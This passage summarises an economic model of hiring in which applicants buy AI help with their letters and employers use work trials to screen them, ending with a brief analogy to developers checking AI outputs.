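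Longer work trials do not always solve the problem. In one of Vaccari's examples, 95% of applicants are able, and AI initially helps them distinguish themselves. When a rule makes much longer trials available, able applicants need less help with their letters. The company selling the AI then earns more by helping weak applicants blend in, so employers cannot tell the two groups apart. If the trials are demanding enough to deter weak applicants on their own, able applicants stop buying AI assistance and employers can identify them again.

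Employers may also check too much or too little, because they weigh accuracy against their own costs and ignore the burden on applicants. They may pay for trials that push applicants into an expensive contest over letters, or refuse trials that would save applicants effort without making hiring more accurate. The model describes people, not trained policies, but developers who add checks face a similar question, since undetected errors harm users and checking may mean higher prices or slower answers for them.
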